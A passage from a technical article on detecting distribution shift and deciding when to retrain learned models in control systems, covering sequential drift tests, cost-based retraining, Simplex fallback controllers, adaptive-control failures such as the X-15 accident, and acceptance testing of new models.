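Ignoring the sign of the errors hides the fact that they now tend to fall in one direction. With support vector regression, at least a quarter of the runs in the second row raised no alarm within the 1,000 red wines. In some runs, the capital also stopped growing after a while because the method ranks new scores against past ones, which by then included scores for red wines.

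The gambler loses nearly all its capital over a long period without change. In simulations of such periods, the median capital after a million observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, a loss of about 0.4 percent per observation. At that rate, the capital falls to around 10⁻¹⁷ after 10,000 observations, and winning it back at a factor of 1.45 per observation takes more than 100 additional observations.

Vovk and colleagues add two older procedures for long-running systems. CUSUM compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the ratios of the current capital to each earlier value. Both can react quickly after a long quiet period, but their guarantee is weaker. With a threshold of c, a false alarm takes at least c observations on average, but any particular one may come much sooner. In simulations with a threshold of one million, a quarter of the false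 alarms came before observation 320,000.

The full scheme trains three models on different parts of the data and runs a separate gambler for each. At an alarm threshold of 100, the probability of ever retraining by mistake is at most 3 percent if one alarm is enough to start retraining, and at most 1.5 percent if two are required.

### Changed inputs and larger errors

The fastest score in the wine experiment measured only how far a wine's chemical properties were from those of the nearest wine in the training set. With this score, the capital reached 100 after a median of 29 red wines. But the score does not use the wine's quality, so it cannot show whether the predictions have become worse.

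Inputs can change while the error stays small. If the vehicle enters a new stretch of track where the slopes follow the same pattern as before, its positions are new but the learned drift may still be accurate. The error can also grow while the inputs stay the same, as when the wind changes on a familiar stretch. A test based only on positions would trigger retraining in the first case and fail to detect the larger error in the second.

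Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object to retraining whenever exchangeability fails, because the shift may be harmless. In one of their examples, the share of one class drops from 70 to 30 percent, but the two classes are so far apart that the model still classifies almost every case correctly. Vovk and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that a score based on prediction errors will not react to changed inputs if the model still predicts well. Such a score can still react to a harmless change in the errors, including an improvement.

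Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the increase in average loss directly. The operator chooses a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and an acceptable increase. The algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the loss under the original conditions and a lower confidence bound on the loss in operation. It raises an alarm when

lower bound in operation > upper bound originally + acceptable increase.

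For example, if the original error rate is at most 6 percent and the operator accepts 5 percentage points more, the alarm is raised only when the lower bound on the current error rate is above 11 percent. This bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every case. The probability of ever raising an alarm without a harmful change is at most a chosen δ, even if conditions drift gradually.

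The test monitors the average loss since the start, so a long good record can hide a recent failure when conditions drift. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5 percent for 10,000 cases and 15 percent afterwards. The average since the start reaches 10 percent only after another 10,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when the first one fires. As with CUSUM, the guarantee is then on the average time to a false alarm.

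Such a test can detect severe failures sooner than mild ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay of its method is inversely related to the increase in loss.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates harmless from harmful changes in more detail, using mortgages. When interest rates fall, more borrowers repay early, and a model that predicts repayments can mispredict how many will do so but still identify which borrowers are most likely to. Xu's test takes the monthly number of repayments as given and checks only whether the model's scores still separate the borrowers who repaid from those who did not. If only the number is off, the operator can correct the predicted number without reviewing the whole model.

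One of Xu's triggers is similar to checking for an empty parameter set, but it uses statistical confidence sets. It starts a new confidence set every month for the slope that links scores to repayments, and it fires when the sets have no value in common. If the slope is constant, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. On data from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, the trigger signalled in April 2018 that the scores of a model unchanged since 2015 had become less informative. In August 2019, it signalled that the scores of a model retrained every year had become more informative. Xu also tested whether the slope was below an acceptable minimum, and this test did not fire for either model, so a detectable change can still be within tolerance.

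### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The vehicle can measure its model's error within a fraction of a second, but a bank may wait months to find out whether a prediction was right. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test still works if outcomes arrive late and in batches, because it can process each batch when it arrives, but the delay adds to the detection time. If outcomes take 30 days and the test needs 10 days' worth of them, the model has been failing for 40 days by the time the test raises an alarm.

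When true outcomes are scarce, a second model can predict the missing ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines these synthetic outcomes with a few true ones and tests whether the average loss has risen too far above its normal level. The general idea is to use the true outcomes to correct for errors in the synthetic ones. Suppose the error rate over 10,000 cases is 8 percent when measured against synthetic outcomes. In 100 cases with known outcomes, the synthetic outcomes give 7 errors and the true outcomes give 12. The corrected estimate is 8 + 5 = 13 percent. The correction rests on only 100 cases, so its uncertainty limits how soon the alarm can fire. Those cases must also be representative. A bank that sees repayments only from applicants it approved cannot use them to correct the synthetic outcomes for applicants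 it rejected.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a way to monitor loss without observing true outcomes during operation. It covers models that keep adjusting to new inputs, so it monitors the loss of the changing sequence of models instead of the original one. The test uses the models' own uncertainty to infer whether the loss has risen. It therefore has the same weakness as uncertainty triggers, because it cannot distinguish a model that is confident but wrong from one that is right. Its reliability depends heavily on the assumptions needed to estimate error without outcomes.

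The operator can also pay to learn some outcomes, for instance by having experts check selected cases. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes several recent methods for this, including one that uses evidence of drift to decide how many cases to check. Cheap signals, such as changes in the inputs, can then guide the checks, while the errors found determine whether to retrain.

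### Whether retraining is worth its cost

Even a real increase in error may not justify retraining. New data, computation and testing cost money, and the old model may be good enough for as long as it will still be used. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) expresses the cost of retraining as a number of wrong predictions, so that it can be compared with the cost of keeping the old model. Its algorithm, CARA, retrains when the estimated cost of keeping the old model is too high.

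Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the costs over a fixed number of periods. If every period has the same number of predictions, the total is proportional to

α × (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in all periods.

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose retraining costs $1,000, a wrong prediction costs $1 and there are 10,000 predictions per period, so α = 0.1. Over the next three periods, the old model would have error rates of 15, 17 and 19 percent and a new one 10, 11 and 12 percent. Retraining would save 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.18 in the same units as α, or $1,800. This is more than the $1,000 cost, so retraining is worthwhile, but it would not be if it cost $9,000.

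Regol and colleagues forecast these future error rates, along with the uncertainty in each forecast, using a simple regression on the performance of earlier models. Their algorithm, UPF, compares the 95th percentile of the total cost with and without retraining and chooses the option with the lower value. Using a high percentile protects against forecasts that turn out too optimistic.

These are the results for a data set of Australian electricity prices, averaged over several trials:

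| Rule | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detector (ADWIN, 5 percent) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The shift detector doesn't use the retraining cost, so it behaves the same whether that cost is high or low. UPF came close to the ideal when the cost was high, but when it was low, UPF retrained less than half as often as would have been best.

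Over a range of values for α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven data sets. CARA was slightly better at predicting flight delays, although according to the paper's text UPF was best on all seven. Some of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 for detecting fake reviews. The largest improvement was in classifying photographs of wild animals, where UPF's cost was 3.05, against 3.74 for the next best method.

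A cost-based retraining rule treats a wrong prediction as an expense that savings elsewhere can offset. This suits fraud detection or price forecasts, but an average error rate can hide a single error that sends the vehicle into a wall. The vehicle's operator could use a cost rule to decide whether to reduce a model error from 0.06 to 0.03 m/s, since both are below the tolerance of 0.10 m/s. Above the tolerance, the trigger must fire whatever retraining costs.

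## Staying safe between the trigger and the new model

A trigger set at the vehicle's tolerance of 0.10 m/s works only if the vehicle can update its model instantly. Updating takes time, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. Either the trigger has to fire early enough for the old model to stay within tolerance until the new one is ready, or a fallback controller has to take over.

### How early the trigger must fire

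Suppose the vehicle moves away from its data at 0.05 m/s. The model's error bound grows by 0.2 m/s per metre, so it rises by 0.01 m/s each second. If retraining takes 2 seconds, a trigger that fires at 0.10 m/s lets the bound reach 0.12 m/s before the new model arrives. To keep the bound within 0.10 m/s, the threshold can be at most 0.10 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.08 m/s.

The new model is already 2 seconds old when it arrives. Its latest measurement dates from the moment the trigger fired, and the vehicle has moved 0.1 metres since then, so the bound falls to 0.04 m/s instead of 0.02. If the computer can work on only one model at a time, this model also has to last until the next one is ready. With a retraining time of T seconds, its latest measurement is by then at least 2T seconds old, so the vehicle needs

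0.02 + 0.01 × 2T ≤ 0.10.

The longest retraining time that satisfies this is 4 seconds.

| Retraining time | Highest safe threshold | Bound when the new model arrives | Bound just before the next model can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.08 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.06 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 5 s | 0.05 m/s | 0.07 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

At 4 seconds, every new model sets off the trigger as soon as it arrives, so the computer retrains continuously. At 5 seconds, the bound exceeds the tolerance even with continuous retraining, so no trigger threshold can prevent it.

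The condition allows the vehicle to cover at most 0.2 metres during one retraining, whatever its speed. At 1.5 m/s, retraining must therefore finish within 0.13 seconds. Dai and colleagues cite computing times of about 40 and 200 milliseconds for two accelerated Gaussian process methods, which would allow speeds of up to 5 m/s and 1 m/s respectively. With the same computing times, a robot with a control period of 1 millisecond would have to rely on a single measurement for up to 80 or 400 control steps.

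Halving the vehicle's speed doubles the permitted retraining time. Adding a second computer that starts training the next model when the first computer is halfway through its own would raise the limit from 4 to about 5.3 seconds, because the latest measurement in use would then be no older than 1.5 times the retraining time.

An early threshold helps only if the error grows at a limited rate. A sudden change in the wind can push the error past the threshold and the tolerance at once.

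### Triggers that allow for computing time

In *Can Learning Deteriorate Control?*, Dai and colleagues derive a threshold that accounts for the delay. They include the time needed to evaluate the model as well as to update it, so the controller always uses a prediction for a place that the system has already left. For the vehicle, their threshold simplifies to

k · max(|e|, 0.05) − 2T · (k(F + F_d) + L·F),

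where T is now the longest computing time, F and F_d are the highest speeds of the vehicle and its target, and L is the fastest rate at which the true drift can vary along the track. Without a delay, and with the vehicle inside its limit, this is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m/s, the familiar tolerance. The second term lowers the threshold in proportion to the delay.

If both speeds are at most 0.05 m/s and L is 0.5 m/s per metre, the second term is 0.45T. The threshold can't usefully fall below 0.02 m/s, the bound at a fresh data point, so T can be at most about 0.18 seconds. That limit is far shorter than the 4 seconds above, mainly because the general proof allows for the vehicle and its target moving apart at full speed during two delays.

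The proof also requires T to be less than 1/(2L), which is 1 second for the vehicle. An outdated prediction leaves an error that can make the system move faster, and faster movement makes the prediction more outdated. If T exceeds this limit, the proof can no longer bound the system's speed.

Learning during operation can therefore give a weaker guarantee than a model trained beforehand. Suppose earlier measurements keep the vehicle's error bound at 0.06 m/s along the whole track. A model that retrains continuously has a bound of up to 0.02 + 0.02T m/s, which is lower only if T is less than 2 seconds. Updating a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the square of the number of data points, whereas predicting with a finished model takes time proportional to that number. Deleting old data limits the delay. Dai and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for any deletion rule, although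 a poor rule leads to more updates and larger jumps in the control input.

They tested these effects on a simulated system with two states. With a fixed model and delays of 0.5 or 2 time units, the tracking error could be larger than with no learned model. The proof covers neither delay, because its range for this system ends just below 0.5. Reducing the delay below 0.1 made little further difference. When the delay grew with the number of data points, the largest tracking error was lowest at about 90 points, because fewer points made the model less accurate and more made it too slow.

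With the trigger on, the algorithm used 197 of 900 available measurements when the maximum delay was 0.1, but 115 of 118 when it was 0.45. At the longer delay, the algorithm updated almost continuously, as the vehicle does when retraining takes 4 seconds.

The 2026 paper by Dai and colleagues moves the learning to a remote computer and adds a second trigger that decides when to send new measurements over the network. A fresh control command takes effect almost immediately, but the algorithm has to decide on a model update well before it needs the result. At the start of each computation, it therefore

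1. calculates how large the tracking error could become while the computer is busy and the controller still uses the previous prediction,
2. extends this calculation through the following computation, when the controller will use the new prediction, on the assumption that the model gets no new data,
3. adds a data point if the error could exceed its permitted limit at any time in these two periods.

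In a 10-second simulation of a robot arm with seven joints, the algorithm added 192 data points in 1,179 predictions and used 1,251 of 2,000 possible transmissions. Its tracking error was similar to that of a scheme that updated the model at every prediction and used every transmission.

The simulation was an easier case than the one that motivates the paper. A prediction with an update took at most 20 milliseconds, half the time cited for the faster of the two real methods, and the control period was 5 milliseconds instead of 1. The theory also assumes that the maximum computing time is known. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case calculation causes more updates than necessary.

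In both papers, the system keeps running on the old model while the computer prepares the new one. If the error bound is wrong, no other controller takes over.

### Handing control to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture provides such a controller. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. Replacing a learned model is therefore close to its original purpose.

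The Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple verified controller as the fallback, and a decision module that chooses between them. The fallback can guarantee safety only from certain states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable. These states all satisfy the safety limits, and if the fallback takes over in one of them, the system stays in recoverable states from then on.

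The decision module has to switch while the state is still recoverable. It checks only at intervals, so a common method shrinks the recoverable region by the distance the state could move between two checks. Lowering the retraining threshold from 0.10 to 0.08 m/s followed the same reasoning. As alternatives, Phan and colleagues list simulating the next step and calculating every state the system could reach during it.

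The earlier rover travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the decision module checks it every 0.1 seconds and the rover accelerates at 1 m/s² until the next check, it covers 0.205 metres and reaches 2.1 m/s. It then needs another 2.205 metres to stop, so the fallback must take over when the nearest obstacle is 2.41 metres away.

If wet ground halves the braking force, that distance grows to about 4.6 metres. A decision module that still assumes dry ground would switch to the fallback too late. The fallback's guarantee therefore depends on a model, and the event that makes retraining necessary may invalidate this model as well as the learned one. Engineers need to calculate the recoverable region for the worst conditions they want to cover.

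The vehicle on the track could use a fallback that ignores the learned drift and raises the gain to k = 20 per second. If the drift never exceeds 0.8 m/s and the motor responds almost instantly, the tracking error settles within 0.8/20 = 0.04 m, inside the 0.05 m limit. The vehicle could also add up to 0.2 m/s of excitation without exceeding the limit, since (0.8 + 0.2)/20 = 0.05. The high gain amplifies sensor noise, but this matters less if the fallback runs only briefly. But with the slow motor from the earlier example, the vehicle would oscillate at this gain, and a varying drift could push it well outside the limit.

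Checking whether a state is recoverable does not measure the learned model's quality. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a broader condition, that the learned controller may act only while the assumptions that support it still hold. Applied to the retraining rule, this condition would make the decision module switch to the fallback when either the state is about to become unrecoverable or the retraining trigger fires.

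Phan and colleagues point out that in the traditional design, the fallback then stays in control forever. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that switches back once the system is safe and stable. Switching back should require more than the condition for leaving no longer being met, or the system may keep switching between controllers. In their rover experiment, Phan and colleagues therefore return control only when the rover is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Likewise, the vehicle could leave normal operation when its error bound reaches 0.08 m/s and resume it once the bound is below 0.05 m/s and the new model has passed its test.

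The switch can also cause a sudden jump in the control input. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the switch with a weighted sum of the two controllers' outputs. This makes the transition smoother, but combining two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average can steer the vehicle straight into it.

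A small recoverable region forces the decision module to switch often, even when the high-performance controller is performing well. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by using several fallback controllers for a mobile robot. Their method calculates safe regions for the current context during operation and can switch between fallbacks, which gives the high-performance controller a larger region to operate in. They report that the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

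### A complete cycle

The algorithm by von Rohr and colleagues uses a robust controller as its fallback, both after a change and while it learns. This controller runs with excitation until the learned controller takes over, and it returns when the cost leaves its expected range. The learned controller has to stabilise the most plausible 99 percent of the systems that the data still allow. The cost test extends the one by Schlüter and colleagues from a single model to a distribution of possible systems.

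Von Rohr and colleagues choose the length of the learning phase by minimising the expected cost until the next change,

N × (cost while learning) + (D − N) × (cost of the controller learned from N samples),

where D is the time between changes, counted in samples. Since nobody knows D in advance, the algorithm uses a known minimum. This assumption is essential, because a change soon after learning would make the new controller obsolete before it had repaid the cost of excitation. If the best N is zero, the robust controller stays in place.

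In an example with one state and at least 5,000 samples between changes, the best length for the learning phase was 664 samples. With 100 samples, the system remained too uncertain for a good controller. With 2,500, the controller was almost optimal, but learning took up half of the available time. In a second example with three states and at least 10,000 samples between changes, the best length was 549 samples. The algorithm keeps only every twentieth measurement to reduce the dependence between samples, so this learning phase lasts 10,980 steps.

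In a simulation of the second example, using the robust controller alone had at least three times the cost of the full cycle. The algorithm missed the last change, so it avoided another high-cost learning phase but kept using a controller designed for the previous system. This is safe only if that controller also keeps the new system within its limits, which the cost test doesn't check.

A delay in detection can also be dangerous, because the test adds up the cost over 200 steps and the learned controller may be unstable after a change. Without any control, deviations in the example's average system can grow about 118-fold in 200 steps. Von Rohr and colleagues assume that the cost stays bounded until the next test, and suggest switching back to the robust controller sooner if the state exceeds set limits. A Simplex decision module could enforce such limits.

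One of the published settings also appears to be wrong. The probability of a false alarm in each test is at most

1 − ν(1 − η),

with η = 0.002 and, as printed, ν = 0.05. This gives 0.95, which is useless as a limit on false alarms. The paper describes ν as a high confidence level, and ν = 0.95 would give about 0.05, so the printed value is probably a mistake.

Even a 5 percent limit on false alarms is too loose for the paper's theorem, which states that the cycle's average cost is no higher than the robust controller's. With one test every 200 steps, this limit allows about 50 false alarms in 200,000 steps, the shortest period between changes. The learning phases after those alarms would take more than 500,000 steps. The actual false-alarm rate must have been much lower, or the cycle could not have reduced the cost so much. The threefold reduction is therefore a result of this simulation,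 and the theorem does not support it.

### When no safe fallback exists

The cycle by von Rohr and colleagues depends on one controller that stabilises nearly every possible system, which doesn't always exist. For example, if a fault might reverse the effect of a vehicle's motor, a correction that moves the vehicle toward its target without the fault would move it away with the fault, so no fixed feedback gain works in both cases.

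Engineers may be able to prepare a controller for each case, but the system must then identify which case applies before it leaves its limits. The method by Jäger and colleagues can choose among fallbacks only because each already has a known safe region.

Operators can also restrict the system to states from which a fallback exists. The rover needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s but only 0.5 metres from 1 m/s, so a lower speed limit makes braking a safe fallback in narrower spaces. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a vehicle that can stop safely can also keep its error bound from growing by stopping, provided the drift at that place doesn't change.

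If the system has to keep running on the old model, the delay-aware triggers are the closest substitute for a fallback. They require a valid error bound, a limit on how fast it grows and a short enough retraining time.

Collecting data beforehand, as the vehicle does on its first pass, reduces the need to retrain in a dangerous place. If the wind might still change abruptly there and no controller can cope with the result, the operator should not rely on the learned model for safety. Retraining can still improve performance, but it would come too late to prevent an accident.

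## Retraining the model and approving its replacement

The fallback controller gives the vehicle time to retrain its model, but the new model can turn out worse than the old one. The training data may lack information the model needs or describe conditions that no longer exist. A model can also fit every measurement and still lead to an unstable controller.

### Data gathered under feedback

In the earlier examples, one subtraction gave the drift because the engineer knew how strongly the motor acts. Suppose the engineer doesn't know this, and the tracking error follows

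e' = a e + b u,

where u is the controller's correction, a describes how the error changes on its own and b is the motor's effect. The true values are a = 0 and b = 1. With the correction u = −2e, the error decays at 2 per second, so the data reveal only that a − 2b = −2.

The values a = −3 and b = −0.5 also satisfy this equation. In that model, the error decays by itself and the correction slows the decay. An engineer who wants a decay rate of 4 per second would then choose u = +2e, since −3 − 0.5 × 2 = −4. On the real vehicle, this gives e' = 2e, so the error grows more than sevenfold every second. More data from the same controller would not help, because every measurement satisfies the same equation.

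Parameters are identifiable if only one set of values can explain the data. The engineer can make them identifiable here by temporarily changing the gain. With u = −e, the error decays at 1 per second, so a − b = −1, and the two equations give a = 0 and b = 1. Adding excitation also works, because the input then no longer depends only on the tracking error. The vehicle's fallback allowed 0.2 m/s of excitation. If the input alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 m/s and the velocity noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, 100 independent readings determine b to within about 5 percent. With half the excitation, the vehicle would need four times as many readings for the same precision.

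Nonlinear models can fail in a more surprising way. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, constructs a system in which every estimate fits all past data exactly but the state grows without limit. The next state is

y⁺ = u − 2y · h(y − θ),

where h is a narrow bump that equals 1 at zero and vanishes beyond 0.25. The true θ is 0, the target is 0 and the system starts at y = 1, outside the bump. An input of zero would therefore bring it to the target in one step.

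With no data yet, the algorithm may estimate θ = 1, which places the bump at the current state. The controller compensates with u = 2, and the state moves to 2. This measurement rules out a bump at 1, but θ = 2 still fits everything observed. The controller now applies u = 4, and the state doubles at every step.

Li proves that the controller is stable, even without excitation, if the parameters must lie in a known bounded set and some further conditions hold. If θ has to lie between −10 and 10, the bump can follow the state to 8 but not to 16. At 16, the model predicts correctly, and the state returns to 0. The guarantee concerns the long-run average of the tracking error, so it does not rule out the excursion to 16. If the safety limit is below 16, a fallback controller still has to intervene.

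### Stale data and forgotten conditions

Old measurements can slow learning after conditions change. Suppose the vehicle has 1,000 readings of a 0.3 m/s drift at one place, the wind raises the drift to 0.7 m/s, and the model averages all readings. The model needs 3,000 new readings to reduce its error to the tolerance of 0.10 m/s, which takes 30 seconds at 100 readings per second.

A forgetting factor λ speeds this up by multiplying the weight of every old reading by λ whenever a new one arrives. The model error falls below 0.10 m/s after 138 readings with λ = 0.99 and after 14 readings with λ = 0.9. The faster setting averages over fewer readings, so it roughly triples the random error in the estimate, from about 0.0035 to 0.0115 m/s.

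The forgetting factor also removes information that may become useful again. With λ = 0.99, the weight of the old readings falls below 0.01 percent within ten seconds. If the wind then drops, the vehicle has to relearn the calm conditions from scratch.

Neural networks can forget without any such factor, because the same weights determine the predictions for many different inputs. Training on data from windy days can change the predictions for calm ones. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, note that developers combine new and historical data to avoid this "catastrophic forgetting".

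Combining the data helps only if the model's inputs distinguish the conditions. If position is the only input, a model trained on both calm and windy readings predicts a drift between 0.3 and 0.7 m/s, which is wrong on most days. With a wind sensor, engineers can add wind speed as an input and keep both sets of data. If the change is permanent, such as a regraded slope, they should delete the old readings from that place.

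### Adaptive loops that drift

The dangers are greater when an algorithm keeps changing the controller while the system runs. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) explains several ways this has gone wrong and their remedies.

Bursting starts when the parameter estimates drift during quiet operation. A forgetting factor makes this drift worse by discarding informative old data. Eventually the estimates produce an unstable controller and the system starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides informative data, the estimates recover, and the system becomes quiet until the next burst. A rule that stops learning when the data contain too little information can prevent bursting.

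The MIT rule, an early method that adjusts a parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error, can fail unpredictably. In a typical design, the speed of adaptation grows with the square of the command, so a controller that worked in tests with small commands may become unstable with large ones.

Anderson also discusses a famous counterexample by Rohrs. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) studied how existing adaptive controllers behave when the model omits fast dynamics and unmeasured disturbances affect the output. They found that certain inputs and disturbances can make the controller gain grow without bound, until the omitted dynamics make the loop unstable.

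A simple adaptive rule can do the same to the vehicle. Suppose the motor responds 0.1 seconds late, which the model omits. With a fixed gain, the loop is stable only if k is below π/(2 × 0.1) = 15.7 per second. The adaptive rule increases the gain whenever there is a tracking error, at the rate

k' = 10 e²,

with e in metres and k in units per second. A constant model error of 0.4 m/s keeps the tracking error above zero, so the gain never stops rising. At first, this looks like success. The tracking error falls from 0.20 m at k = 2 to about 0.03 m just below the stability limit. After about 13 minutes, the gain passes the limit and the vehicle begins to oscillate with growing amplitude. If the rule ignored tracking errors below 0.05 m, the gain would stop rising at k = 8.

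The same delay illustrates another of Anderson's points, that an identified model may be valid only for a limited range of controllers. At k = 2, the delayed vehicle's tracking error decays at about 2.6 per second. A model without the delay can reproduce this by overstating the motor's effect by 30 percent. It then predicts that a gain of 20 would make the error decay at 26 per second, but the real vehicle would be unstable. Engineers can reduce this risk by raising the gain in small steps and comparing the vehicle's behaviour with the model's prediction after each step.

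### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, which it used on 65 flights starting in December 1961. The system adjusted feedback gains rather than learning a model, but it too relied on an indirect signal that could cause wrong adjustments.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a set amplitude. The highest gain the aircraft could tolerate varied greatly between thin and dense air, and this method tracked it without measuring the air. Pilots found this X-15 much easier to fly outside the atmosphere and during re-entry than the two with fixed-gain systems.

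But the oscillation was an unreliable measure of how close the loop was to instability. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could look like an oscillation and reduce the gain when the aircraft needed it. Large, slow signals were more dangerous because they saturated the electronics and hid the real oscillation, so the system raised the gain beyond the stable limit. The oscillation then grew until the control surfaces moved at their maximum speed.

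On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 launches from its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | An experiment's motor disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
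| 10:34:37 | The adaptive system begins a sustained oscillation |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident. Management had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground control did not abort the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the forces from its oscillating control surfaces. NASA's 1971 account gives more emphasis to the loss of damping, which let the aircraft's motions after the spin continue until the loads exceeded its structural limits.

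The official record therefore supports the claim that adaptive control contributed to the accident, but not that it was the only cause. NASA takes the same position in *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a detailed simulation and used later theory to design an adaptive controller with a proof of stability.

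Switching off the adaptive system would probably have prevented the oscillation, according to Barshi and colleagues. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he changed to manual control, but the evidence indicates that he forgot under an extremely high workload. The aircraft broke up only 17 seconds after the oscillation began. When there is so little time, the system should therefore return to the fallback controller automatically.

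### Testing the new model

These failures suggest an order for the acceptance test:

1. Recompute the error bound on data that played no part in training. Engineers should hold out whole trips or stretches of track, because readings taken a few centimetres apart are nearly identical. If they want 95 percent confidence that the bound fails in less than 1 percent of cases, they need at least 299 independent test cases without a violation.
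2. Compare the bound with the tolerance of the controller that will use the model. At k = 2, a bound of 0.06 m/s is within the tolerance of 0.10 m/s, but at k = 1 the tolerance is only 0.05 m/s and the model fails.
3. Test old and new conditions separately. Suppose the average error is 0.03 m/s on the 90 percent of test cases with calm air and 0.13 m/s on the rest. The overall average of 0.04 m/s looks fine, although the model is unusable in wind.
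4. Run the new model beside the old one on the same live inputs, without letting the new model influence the controller. Engineers can then compare both sets of predictions with what the vehicle does.
5. Hand over control gradually and keep a way back. The vehicle might first use the new model at low speed and far from obstacles, with the fallback controller ready to take over.

The first step requires a new calculation, even if the method stays the same. The earlier bound assumed that the model error changes by at most 0.2 m/s per metre. A retrained model with sharper bends might raise that limit to 0.5 m/s per metre. At 0.3 metres from the data, the bound would then be 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.17 m/s instead of 0.08 m/s, although the drift has not changed.

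Repeating a test on new candidates also makes it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. If engineers train 20 inadequate models, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. They should therefore use fresh test data for the final candidate or set a stricter limit for each attempt.

After the retrained model passes the second step, the vehicle can resume normal operation only if the new bound is also below the stricter limit for switching back, which was 0.05 m/s in the earlier example.

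A study of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway illustrates the need for separate conditions. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, compares two neural networks that estimate the distance from the centreline using camera images. The first was good overall but had a small bias on one side of the line. The second was better there but made substantial errors far from the line on the other side. Replacing either network with the other would have corrected some errors and introduced new ones.

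Both networks worked satisfactorily in the complete system because the controller was robust to their errors. Engineers therefore need to test the network alone as well as the complete system. If they test only the complete system, they can miss an error that would matter with a less tolerant controller. They can also reject a model that is good enough if they test only the network. However, tests of the complete system are slow. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so 1,000 consecutive runs would take 50 hours.

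Running the new model in the background is also a limited test, because the old model or the fallback controller still determines where the vehicle goes. The comparison therefore does not cover states that the vehicle would reach only under the new model. In the delay example, both models could predict well at k = 2 and the new controller could still fail at k = 20. The handover in the fifth step is gradual for this reason.

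If the new model has to be withdrawn, the system should usually return to the fallback controller. If the old model triggered retraining because its error was too large, restoring it would bring back the original danger. The old model is a suitable replacement only if it still meets the tolerance, for example because the retraining was meant to save energy. Engineers also need to store each model with its controller, error bound and trigger settings, since an old model with a new threshold is an untested combination.

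### Why the safety case does not carry over

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Picardi and colleagues earlier developed AMLAS, a method for building such a case for a machine-learning component. The method covers the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

Retraining produces a different model, and engineers may not be able to predict how even a small change in the data will affect it. The test results in the safety case come from the old model, so they are no longer evidence that the system is safe. Picardi and colleagues write that current practice would require a complete new assessment.

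Parts of the argument may still hold. For the vehicle, the tolerance of 0.10 m/s follows from the gain and the 0.05 m safety limit, so it stays the same if neither changes. Records of the sensor's noise also remain valid. The error bound, the test results and the expected range of the control cost depend on the model, so they need new evidence.

"Transfer assurance", as Picardi and colleagues call their proposal, would reuse the valid parts in three stages:

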